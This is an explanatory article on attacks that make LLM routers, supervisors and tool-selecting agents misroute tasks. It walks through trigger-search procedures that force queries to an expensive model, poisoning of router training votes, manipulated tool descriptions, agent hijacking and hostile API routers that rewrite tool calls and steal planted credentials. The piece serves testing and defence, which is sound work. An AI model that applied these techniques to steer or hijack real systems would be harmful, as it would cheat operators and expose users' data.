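# Attacks that make an LLM orchestrator send tasks to the wrong tool, model or agent

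## How an orchestrator chooses a model, a tool or an agent

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Many products combine several LLMs with tools such as search engines and databases, and one component, the orchestrator, decides which of them handles each task. The orchestrator may itself be an LLM or a much smaller classifier. The models, tools and agents it can give tasks to are its specialists. An agent is an LLM that works through a task in steps and calls tools along the way. The orchestrator's decision depends on text, some of which is written by outsiders. By wording that text carefully, an attacker can sometimes cause a misroute, in which a task goes to a specialist that would not otherwise have received it.

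Orchestrators save money and let developers give each kind of task to a component built for it. At the illustrative 2026 prices in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026), the most expensive models cost about 25 times as much per token as the cheapest, although small models handle most routine requests about as well as expensive ones. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) lists Unify, Martian and NotDiamond among the companies that sell routing as a service. OpenAI built a real-time router into GPT-5, and an estimate cited in *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's savings from it at about $1.86 billion a year. Still, most production systems in 2026 send every request to one fixed model, according to Elbakoury and colleagues.

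An online shop's customer-support assistant might use a supervisor LLM to pass each message to one of four specialists, depending on its topic: a billing agent that can look up charges and issue refunds, an orders agent that tracks parcels, a document tool that searches the shop's manuals and policies, and a web-search tool. A router also chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one for each query, depending on its difficulty. A complaint about a double charge belongs with billing however the customer words it, but it could be a routine lookup or a complicated dispute, so the topic alone does not determine which model should handle it.

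### Routers that score the query

A router picks one model for each query. The usual design has a function S that gives the query q a score, and a threshold τ:

R(q) = strong if S(q) ≥ τ, otherwise weak.

The strong model is more capable and more expensive than the weak one. Suppose the shop sets τ at 0.25. A question about when a parcel will arrive might score 0.12 and go to the weak model, while a request to reconcile three partial refunds might score 0.41 and go to the strong one. Raising τ sends more requests to the weak model, which saves money but lowers the quality of the answers.

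*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known open routers. They score each query by the estimated probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer to the weak model's. They learned to do this from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Any given pair of models had too few comparisons to learn from, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by rating, called the top two tiers strong and the third weak, and kept only the query and the winner. For some versions, they added about 120,000 examples judged by GPT-4, which cost about $700.

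They published four ways of computing the score.

Similarity ranking needs no training in advance. It converts the new query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that with the embeddings of all the past queries. Votes on more similar queries count for more. Each vote has a weight of 10 to the power 1 + s, where s is the similarity, so a vote on a near-identical query (s = 1) counts ten times as much as a vote on an unrelated one (s = 0). The router then fits one strength coefficient for each model, ξ_s and ξ_w, to the weighted votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. The score is 1/(1 + e^(ξ_w − ξ_s)).

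Matrix factorisation comes from recommendation systems, where it predicts how well an item will suit a user. Here it predicts how well a model M will answer a query q. Each model gets a learned vector v_M, the query has an embedding v_q, and the predicted quality is

δ(M, q) = w₂ᵀ(v_M ⊙ (W₁ᵀv_q + b)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and w₂, W₁ and b are learned numbers. The router subtracts the weak model's predicted quality from the strong model's and squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1.

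The BERT classifier uses a small language model, released in 2018, that reads text without generating any. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), it assigns probabilities to three outcomes: the strong model wins, the two tie, or the weak model wins. The score is the probability that the strong model wins. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is 0.4.

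The LLM classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and accounts of how it works differ. Ong and colleagues describe adding the possible results of a comparison to the model's vocabulary and reading off the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues, who tested it, say it rates the weak model's likely answer from 1 to 5, and the score is one minus the probability of a 4 or a 5. If that probability is 0.7, the query scores 0.3.

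A score means little unless you know which router produced it and what queries that router receives. When Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that half of a sample of multiple-choice exam questions went to the strong model, the BERT classifier needed a threshold of 0.59 and the LLM classifier one of 0.20. Shafran and colleagues found that thresholds tuned on Chatbot Arena queries sent about 98% of exam and school-mathematics questions to the strong model. This leaves an attacker hardly any queries to redirect from the weak model, so a test would show the attack having almost no effect even if the router were easy to manipulate.

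Some systems postpone the choice until they have seen an answer. A cascade calls the cheap model first and calls the expensive model only if the reply fails a check. FrugalGPT, an early example, trained a small model to do the checking. If the cheap call costs c_A, the expensive call costs c_B, and the check accepts a share a of the cheap answers, the expected cost per query is c_A + (1 − a)c_B. The cascade is cheaper than always calling the expensive model only if a exceeds c_A/c_B. An attacker who wants to raise costs therefore has to make the cheap model's answers fail the check, rather than raise a score on the query. A wrong answer that looks well formed can also pass a careless check, so that the query never reaches the better model.

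### Orchestrators that read descriptions

The shop's router chooses between two known models. The shop's supervisor has a harder task, because it must infer what each specialist is good for from its description, which is the name, text and schema that a tool or agent provides about itself.

With four specialists, the supervisor can read every description each time. Doing so with hundreds of tools would take a lot of compute. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps that agents with that many tools use instead. In the retrieval step, one encoder turns the task into an embedding and another does the same for every tool's description. The system keeps the k tools whose embeddings are closest to the task's. In the selection step, a language model receives one prompt containing an opening instruction, the user's request,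 the names and descriptions of the k tools, and a closing instruction to name exactly one tool. To be chosen, a malicious tool needs a description that resembles the task closely enough to reach the shortlist and also leads the language model to select it over the legitimate tools.

Many of these descriptions come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which models discover and call external tools. A developer who connects an MCP server to an agent lets the server's operator write text the agent will read. As Shi and colleagues note, a server can change its description after the agent has approved it, so approval at installation is not enough. If the shop replaced its web-search tool with one from a public directory, the description a reviewer read in March might not be the one the supervisor reads in June.

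Supervisors in multi-agent systems work in much the same way, except that the specialists are agents. In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) explain that this design is appealing because adding an agent often takes no more than writing a paragraph about it. They class the supervisor as a privileged component because its choice determines which agent sees the customer's message and which tools then run. They also note that descriptions are poor evidence of ability even when nobody is cheating, because the people who write them can add wording that tends to attract work.

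A supervisor may also choose an agent or tool several times during a task. When a customer reports a missing parcel and wants a refund, the supervisor may request the delivery record from the orders agent and call the billing agent only after it receives the reply. Each reply is added to the text the supervisor uses to make its next decision. If the web-search tool returns a page written by an attacker, the attacker's text therefore reaches the supervisor mid-task.

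### Why a language model may obey the text it reads

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's description. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists customer-facing chatbots among the exposed systems. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats injection as low-privilege text that takes on the authority of a higher role, and counts only some jailbreaks as injections. Under this definition, a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot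 to write something forbidden, without posing as the shop, has used a jailbreak but not a prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same form, as a sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, contrasts this with databases, where attackers once typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent mechanism, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. Bruce Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), compares the problem to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals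 on the same line as callers' voices, so that anyone with a toy whistle of the right pitch could make free calls. The telephone company eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that LLMs can be separated this way at present, because much of their value comes from letting what they read change what they do.

An orchestrator cannot ignore the descriptions of the tools, models and agents it chooses from, because those descriptions are meant to influence its choice. A flattering description may therefore attract tasks without containing a single command. By contrast, a model that summarises a document can, in principle, ignore every instruction in it.

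Chat systems label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches models to give these sources different weight. To measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, researchers put an unrelated instruction, called a probe, once in the instruction part of a prompt and once in the data part. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, in which a model scores well if it follows the probe in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites work in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, reached success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as good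 engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

A classifier, by contrast, only turns a query into a score. An instruction to use the expensive model affects that score only as any other text would, and Shafran and colleagues found that such plain instructions work poorly against the four RouteLLM designs. Their attacker has to search for text that happens to score high. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap and common kind of router in which the developer prompts a small general-purpose LLM to grade each request as easy, medium or hard and to recommend a model. This router does a classifier's job, but it is an LLM, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the customer's text.

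### Where an attacker can write

An attacker needs to get text into the orchestrator's input or its training process, and can do so through four channels.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Where it enters the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Any customer, or someone who intercepts and alters customers' messages | The supervisor and the router, at the start of a task |
| A specialist's description | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool or agent | The supervisor, whenever it compares specialists |
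| Content returned during a task | Authors of web pages and documents, and any compromised agent | The supervisor, before its next decision |
| Training data | Anyone whose votes or ratings end up in the training set | The router, before the shop deploys it |

The channels that matter depend on the orchestrator. A RouteLLM-style router does not read descriptions, so a malicious tool author has no direct way to influence it. A supervisor built on a general-purpose model reads the query, the descriptions and the returned content. Shafran and colleagues define control plane integrity as the property that hostile inputs cannot make an orchestrator break its designer's policy on which models it uses.

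Attackers can poison a router's training data because routers learn from public votes. RouteLLM keeps only the query and the winner, so a visitor to Chatbot Arena who types the query and casts the vote supplies a complete training example. *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how a dishonest voter could exploit this. The researchers took the tenth of the simple queries that most clearly suited the weak model, put a meaningless phrase in front of each, and recorded the strong model as the winner. They then trained routers on the altered data and measured how many test queries carrying the phrase scored above the threshold. The share was 97.9% with the LLM classifier and 85.9% with matrix factorisation. With similarity ranking, it was 0% for the short phrase and 1.3% for a longer one of 25 tokens. Lin and colleagues attribute this resistance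 to similarity ranking having no trained parameters for the planted examples to change.

The owner of a poisoned router would have trouble noticing, because routing accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 0.2% for matrix factorisation and 4.8% for the LLM classifier. However, the experimenters edited the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to plant a great many votes on a busy public site and guess each time which of two anonymous answers came from the stronger model. A company that retrained its router on its own customers' ratings would be an easier target, since a tenth of its simple queries might be only a few hundred.

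## Defining and measuring a misroute before testing

Before running any attack, a tester needs a written policy on acceptable routes, a description of the attacker, and a record of where the same tasks go without interference. A message that reaches the expensive model may not be a misroute, because the router sends many messages there even when there is no attack.

### The policy and the attacker who breaks it

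Shafran and colleagues formalise control plane integrity using a transcript, which lists every model call the orchestrator makes:

T = (i₁, z₁), (i₂, z₂), …, (i_m, z_m).

Here i_j is the model called at step j and z_j is the text it receives. A router makes one call per query, so its transcript has a single entry. The shop's supervisor would produce a longer transcript for a missing parcel, with an entry for the orders agent and a later one for the billing agent. The definition covers only calls to models, so anyone testing a system with tools should log tool calls in the same way.

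The policy is a predicate, meaning a statement that is either true or false of a batch of transcripts. For a router that handles n queries, a cap on spending might be

P is true if (1/n) Σ 1[i_j = strong] ≤ ε, otherwise false,

where i_j is now the model that receives query j, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. With ε = 0.5, at most half the queries may reach the strong model. The attacker tries to make P false.

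A cap like this misses some misroutes. If the strong model normally gets 70 of the shop's 200 daily queries, an attacker can divert another 25 to it and raise its share to 47.5%, which is within the policy. An attacker who instead sends difficult queries to the weak model moves the share further below the cap. The shop would also need other predicates, for example that every refund dispute reaches the strong model, or that the billing agent issues a refund only after the orders agent has returned a delivery record.

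Shafran and colleagues distinguish two attackers. The unconstrained attacker may submit any text and does not care about the answers. This definition is broad enough to include someone who floods the system with difficult questions, which makes the condition P false even though the router judges each question correctly. The other attacker must modify a given set of queries, keeping either each new query close to the original or the answers close to the original answers. Only in this second case does the tester have an original query whose route can be compared with the new one's.

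An ordinary evasion attack makes a small change to an input so that the system's output changes, as when a few altered words get spam past a filter. The adapting attacker wants to change the route while keeping the strong model's answer as good as its answer to the original query. The two can overlap, since fooling the router's scoring function is itself an evasion of that function. Shafran and colleagues also note that misrouting could help with evasion elsewhere. If a moderation system uses a different model to check for each type of harm, an attacker might get forbidden content through by steering it away from the model trained to recognise it.

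### Who attacks, and what they can see

A user may want better answers than they have paid for. If an application charges 2 cents per query and direct access to the strong model costs 9 cents, a user who forces every query to the strong model gains 7 cents each time, or $700 over 10,000 queries, at the application's expense. Another user may want to run up the application's bill, or to get an unsafe answer from a model that refuses less.

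Zhang and colleagues consider three threats. In two of them, raising costs and worsening answers, the attacker intercepts other people's queries and adds a trigger to the start of each one. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who can rewrite a customer's message could do more direct damage by changing the question. The third threat, getting unsafe answers, requires only a malicious user.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a legitimate supplier who rewrites a tool's name and description to take business from equally capable rivals, which is profitable when the platform charges by use. In Shi and colleagues' study, the supplier publishes a tool that imitates a legitimate one and may steal data once an agent calls it.

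Attackers who plant instructions in web pages, emails and files usually want the agent to do something harmful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls such an attack agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% across five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average doesn't show which tasks succeeded, so CAISI recommends also reporting the results for each task.

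Studies also differ in how much they let the attacker see.

| Study | What the attacker can see | The study's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues | The router's scoring function and parameters | White-box |
| Shafran and colleagues | Only a surrogate router | Black-box |
| Zhang and colleagues | The router's internals, its scores alone, or nothing | White-box, grey-box or box-free |
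| Sneh and colleagues | Rival tools, usage figures and sample queries, but not necessarily the model's design | Black-box |
| Shi and colleagues | The type of task and the platform's public guidelines | No-box |

Studies use labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" differently. Shafran and colleagues call their first attacker white-box, but Zhang and colleagues call the same attack grey-box because it uses only the router's scores. A test report should therefore say what the attacker could read and how many times they could query the system.

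### Deceived routers and hostile ones

In the attacks described so far, someone else deceives an honest orchestrator, but some intermediaries are themselves hostile. The terminology can be confusing because developers call a service that forwards requests to model providers an "API router". *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a service receives a request, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credentials, forwards the request and relays the reply. It does not judge which model suits the query, but it can read everything that passes through. These services are easy to set up, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that users have pulled one popular template for them 1.25 million times.

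Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid API routers, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, injected malicious code. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed. The sample came from resellers and free services, so it is weak evidence about large commercial gateways.

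In these cases nobody had to fool the model, because the API router could rewrite a correct call to the right tool on its way back to the user's machine. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the altered call keeps a valid format, so the machine runs it, and that no mechanism checks it against what the model produced. One API router behaved normally for 50 requests before it began altering calls. Another altered them only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user.

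An honest operator can also end up passing traffic through someone else's compromised service. Liu and colleagues put poorly secured relays online as decoys, which became part of other people's routing chains. The decoys carried about 2 billion tokens, including traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A test that feeds crafted text to an orchestrator will not detect any of this, and a hostile API router could make a sound orchestrator appear to fail. Testers who use such a router should repeat some runs over a direct connection to the provider, though 20 or 30 requests may be too few to reveal a difference.

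### Counting successes

Let t be the specialist the attacker wants tasks to reach, N the number of tasks, R(q) the specialist that receives task q in a clean run, and R(q′) the one that receives it under attack. Two of the most common measures are

selection rate under attack = (number of tasks with R(q′) = t) / N,

attack success rate = (number with R(q) ≠ t and R(q′) = t) / (number with R(q) ≠ t).

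The second formula follows Zhang and colleagues. Shafran and colleagues call the same quantity the upgrade rate when t is the strong model.

Suppose a tester gives the shop's supervisor the same 200 tasks twice, first with an accurate description of the web-search tool and then with a manipulated one. The supervisor sends the tool 40 tasks in the clean run and 130 under attack, including all of the original 40.

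| | Web search under attack | Elsewhere under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search in clean run | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Elsewhere in clean run | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The selection rate is 130/200, or 65%. The attack success rate is 90/160, or 56%, because it excludes the 40 tasks that already went to the tool before the attack. The gap between the two rates widens when the target already receives a large share of tasks. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, the commercial router NotDiamond sent 82% of unmodified queries to the strong model. Their best upgrade rate in that test was 21%, which implies a selection rate of at most about 86%.

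Sneh and colleagues get the same 56% from the totals alone. Their measure, normalised improvement, divides the rise in the selection rate by the largest possible rise, here (65 − 20)/(100 − 20). It matches the attack success rate only if the tool loses none of its original tasks. If the tool had lost 10 of them and gained 100 others, the totals and the normalised improvement would be the same, but the attack success rate would be 100/160, or 62.5%. The tester therefore has to record the route of each task in both runs.

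With large tool libraries, it helps to measure the retrieval step separately. Shi and colleagues define the attack hit rate as the share of tasks for which the malicious tool reaches the shortlist. In their setup, the attack success rate cannot exceed the hit rate, and a large gap between the two means the language model is rejecting a malicious tool that the retriever shortlisted.

The change in router score is the average of S(q′) − S(q) over all queries. It can show that a trigger pushes queries towards the threshold even if they don't cross it. But it is a poor way to compare routers, because some produce scores in a very narrow range. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, triggers raised the similarity-ranking router's score by only 1.6 percentage points on average but still rerouted 89.6% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model.

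None of these numbers shows whether the answers got worse. For that, the tester needs a downstream task score, such as

task score = 100 × (number of correct final answers) / N.

An attack that raises costs can also raise this score, since the strong model answers more of the questions. The trigger itself may also worsen the answers of whichever model receives it. To separate this effect from that of the misrouting, a tester can send the original queries straight to the target model and compare its answers with those it gives to the altered queries.

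When there is no answer key, researchers often use another model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and used a separate classifier to decide whether replies to harmful requests were harmful. The jailbreak success rate is the share of those replies that the classifier labels harmful. Because judges make mistakes, these results are less reliable than routing results taken from a log, which records the route exactly.

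A defence that flags suspicious queries has a false positive rate, the share of legitimate queries it flags, and a true positive rate, the share of attacks it flags. Shafran and colleagues measured rates of 3% and 97% for one simple filter against attackers who made no effort to evade it. If 100 of a shop's 100,000 queries were attacks, that filter would flag 97 of them and 2,997 legitimate queries, so only about one in 32 flagged queries would be an attack. Zhang and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged queries that are attacks with the share of attacks flagged. On their test sets, which are half attacks, a filter that flagged every query would score 0.67.

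Attack success rates are hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many such comparisons to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They argue that a rate is meaningful only alongside the definition of success, the range of goals tested, the limits on the attacker and the way the study combines repeated attempts. Shi and colleagues insert a new tool, which had no tasks before the attack, so their attack success rate equals the tool's selection rate. Sneh and colleagues start from an existing tool that was already selected for about a fifth of its tasks, so an 80% selection rate after the attack would be a smaller gain in their study than in Shi's.

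### Clean runs and repeated runs

A configuration setting cannot replace a measurement from a clean run. Shafran and colleagues tuned their routers to send half of all queries to the strong model, but the actual share before any attack ranged from 43% to 81%, depending on the router and the test set. A policy with ε = 0.5 would already have been violated in most of those cases. The 81% came from a set of 72 questions, so an attack could have rerouted only about 14 of them to the strong model.

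When the attack adds a new tool, the clean run should include the same tool with an honest description. In one of Shi and colleagues' two datasets, each target task already had four or five suitable tools, so the model might have chosen an honestly described new tool for about a fifth of the tasks. That is far below the attack success rates above 90% that they often measured, but it would matter when measuring a weaker attack.

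Small details of presentation also change which tool a model chooses. Sneh and colleagues saw one model strongly prefer whichever tool came first in the list, so they shuffled the order. They also found drastically different selection rates for two tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2". If the manipulated tool has a new name or position, the control needs the same name or position.

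A negative control is a run in which the attack should fail. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes one for attacks on agents that use tools offered by web pages. The attack replaces a legitimate tool with a malicious one. In the control, the replacement happened only after the agent's first tool call, and the success rate was 0%. This supports the explanation that the attack depends on replacing the tool before that call.

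Language models can also give different answers to the same input, and Sneh and colleagues observed some variation even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. In the shop's example, a second clean run might send 8 of the 160 other tasks to web search by chance. The formula would then give an attack success rate of 5% with no attacker present. Running the clean condition twice shows how much of the 56% could be due to this variation. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 160 tasks, a measured 56% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 49% and 64%.

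Triggers also vary between runs because the search for them is partly random, so Shafran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both averaged over ten triggers for each method. Reporting the best attempt instead inflates the result. Sneh and colleagues take the highest selection rate from all rounds of rewriting, ten by default, and count the attack as successful if it beats the original rate. If a tool's true rate were 20% and each round used 100 fresh queries, the best of ten rounds would average about 26% even if the description never changed. Chance alone could explain a rise of five points, but not their largest increase, from about 20% to 81%. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the best description on one set of queries and measuring it on another. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this when they developed new attacks on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their strongest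 new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks kept out of development, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

The best of several attempts is still the right measure when a real attacker can retry easily. CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its attacks, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for all 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked within a few attempts. Testers therefore have to run the repeated attempts, because a single-attempt average cannot predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

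## Testing whether a query can force the expensive model

After recording which model the router picks for each unmodified query, a tester can try to move queries from the weak model to the strong one. This requires adding text that raises the router's score but leaves the question intact.

### Searching for text that raises the score

Shafran and colleagues call such text a confounder gadget. It is a trigger, usually ten tokens long, that the attacker puts in front of the query. They find it by trial and error:

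1. Begin with ten copies of one arbitrary token.
2. Choose one of the ten positions at random.
3. Make 32 variants of the trigger, each with a random token in that position.
4. Put the current trigger and each variant in front of the query, score all 33 texts, and keep the trigger with the highest score.
5. Repeat up to 100 times, stopping early if 25 rounds bring no improvement.

Step 4 can be written as

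c_(t+1) = the c in B that maximises S(c ‖ q),

where B contains the current trigger and its variants, and ‖ joins two texts. Because B includes the current trigger, the score cannot fall from one round to the next. If the shop's parcel question scores 0.12 against a threshold of 0.25, the first round might lift it to 0.13 and the fortieth past 0.25. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, since they can keep climbing until the score stops rising. The finished trigger usually looks like scraps of words, code and several languages run together.

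Repeating the search for every query would be slow, so the main version of the attack runs it once, without a query, to find a trigger that maximises S(c). It then puts that trigger in front of every query. Adding text does not always raise the score, and Shafran and colleagues found many queries for which S(c ‖ q) was lower than S(c). The attack relies on the combined text scoring higher than the query alone. If the trigger scores 0.60 by itself and adding the parcel question lowers the score to 0.38, the question still goes to the strong model.

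An attacker who cannot see the target's scores can run the same search on a surrogate router and hope that the trigger transfers. On one GPU, the search took about half an hour against the similarity-ranking router and under ten minutes against the others.

### How many queries changed route

Shafran and colleagues attacked the four RouteLLM routers with three sets of questions: 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They set the thresholds so that about half of a calibration sample went to the strong model, and made ten triggers for each router. These are the average upgrade rates when the attacker could search on the target itself:

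| | Similarity ranking | Matrix factorisation | BERT classifier | LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

No query moved from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add the trigger to every query without guessing which ones needed it.

Some of this success doesn't depend on the search. Shafran and colleagues also tried ten random tokens, which upgraded 97% of the MT-Bench queries on the similarity-ranking router but only 6% of the MMLU queries on matrix factorisation. Any test should include random tokens as a control, to show whether the router can be fooled without a search. The number of tokens also matters, since five were too few to move the scores and 50 raised the average upgrade rate from 94% to 98%.

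Triggers made on a surrogate router upgraded 70% of queries on average, or 84% with 50 tokens, but the results varied widely between routers. On MMLU, triggers made on the matrix factorisation router upgraded 82% of the similarity-ranking router's weak queries, while triggers made on the BERT classifier upgraded only 16% of the matrix factorisation router's. All four routers were trained on the same human votes, which probably helped the triggers transfer. A router trained on private data might be harder to attack this way.

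In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their 40 triggers on commercial routers, using the MT-Bench questions. Unify, choosing between GPT-4o and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, normally sent 49% of the queries to GPT-4o. The triggers upgraded 79% to 91% of the rest, depending on which open router the triggers came from. On NotDiamond, they upgraded only 15% to 21%, but NotDiamond normally sent only about 13 of the 72 queries to the weak model. When the researchers changed the strong model to o1-mini, NotDiamond sent 46% of queries to the weak model, and the triggers still upgraded only 13% to 16% of them.

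OpenRouter normally sent 96% of queries to Llama 3 70B and the rest to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 triggers moved every query to GPT-4o, and the others changed nothing. An average upgrade rate across the triggers would understate this router's vulnerability, because an attacker can try all 40 and keep one that works.

The triggers rarely made the answers worse. Models sometimes remarked on the jumbled characters but still answered the question. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model to save money. It was only two points better than Mixtral on MMLU, so accuracy there barely changed. A user gains from this attack only if the strong model is better than the weak one at the kind of question the user asks.

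### Why asking for the strong model usually fails

The obvious attack is to tell the router that the query is complex and needs the best model. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions, two of their own and one each from Gemini and GPT-4o, on every combination of router and question set. The upgrade rate, meaning the share of queries originally sent to the weak model that moved to the strong one, was below 10% in 26 of the 48 results and 50% or more in only ten. In 27 cases, the instruction moved a larger share of the strong model's queries down than of the weak model's queries up. With the matrix factorisation router, no instruction upgraded any queries, and on GSM8K all four sent all the strong model's queries to the weak model.

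The formula for matrix factorisation explains how a request for the strong model can backfire. The router subtracts one model's predicted quality from the other's, which leaves

w₂ᵀ((v_strong − v_weak) ⊙ (W₁ᵀv_q + b)).

Everything here except the query's embedding v_q is fixed after training, so added words raise the score only if they move v_q in a particular direction, which the router learned from past votes. Words that mean "this is difficult" don't necessarily do that, and they may move v_q the other way. The other three routers calculate their scores differently, but none of them carries out requests in the query.

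Plain instructions can still work. Gemini's wording upgraded 98% to 100% of queries on the BERT classifier across all three question sets, and all four wordings upgraded every MT-Bench query on the similarity-ranking router. As with random tokens, the wording happened to push the score toward the expensive model. A tester should therefore try a dozen or so phrasings, which takes almost no effort, and report the result for each one separately.

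A newer kind of classifier shows the same weakness more clearly. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that developers use for routing and other tasks. Jev takes a developer's question and untrusted content in separate fields and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Common prompt injections, including direct orders and a forged copy of Jev's own output, changed no correct answers in 10,240 paired tests. The researchers then searched for short suffixes using only the probabilities Jev returned. One suffix per dataset, found using ten documents, flipped the answers for 43% of documents not used in the search, while a neutral note flipped none. The tasks were classifications, such as deciding whether a news story was about sport, so the result is only indirect evidence about choosing between models. Still, a team that tested Jev only with a fixed list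 of common injections would have concluded that it was safe.

Routers that ask a general-purpose LLM to grade each query need separate tests. Elbakoury and colleagues describe instructions hidden in the user's message as a real problem for these routers but report no measurements.

### Attacking a router that reveals only its choice

Most customers of a commercial router can see which model answered, because the bill lists it, but they can't see the router's score. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this situation in *Route to Rome Attack*. They limited themselves to 120 queries to the target, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and limited the suffix to 30 tokens.

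They used the 120 queries to train a surrogate. One router might work nothing like the target, so they combined up to five open routers with a small trainable one:

ŷ = softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_K z_K).

Here z₀ is the small router's list of scores for the target's models, z₁ to z_K are the open routers' lists converted to the same set of models, and softmax turns the total into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights α, which are never negative and add up to 1, until the surrogate's choices match the target's. An open router that resembles the target gets a large weight, and if none does, the surrogate relies more on the small router. When the target was one of the open routers, Tang and colleagues removed it from the surrogate.

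The suffix search then runs entirely on the surrogate. For each position in the suffix, it picks 256 promising replacement tokens using gradients, which estimate how much changing a token would alter the surrogate's output. It tries 64 altered suffixes per round and keeps the best. Gradients from different routers can differ greatly in size, so the researchers rescaled them to stop one router from dominating. Without rescaling, the share of attacked queries that the matrix factorisation router sent to the strong model fell from 95% to 49%. The search begins with one query and adds another each time the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which favours a suffix that works on any query. A full run of 3,000 rounds would take about 26 hours on one processor, though most runs stopped much sooner.

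Tang and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that counts every query reaching a strong model, including those that would have gone there without the suffix. It is therefore a selection rate, the share of queries sent to a strong model. The last column below gives the normalised improvement, which is the increase the suffix achieved as a share of the largest possible increase.

| Router | Strong share, clean | Strong share, with suffix | Part of the possible rise |
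|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% | 89% |
| BERT classifier | 40% | 89% | 82% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | 79% |
| Similarity ranking | 24% | 77% | 70% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | 64% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | 64% |
| LLM classifier | 62% | 81% | 50% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 21% |

The shares are averages over six datasets, three of which were not used to train the surrogate or find the suffix. P2L, which predicts a separate ranking of models for each prompt, resisted the attack best. A stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the share of queries it sent to the strong model to 74%, as the suffix did, so searching for a suffix gained nothing against P2L.

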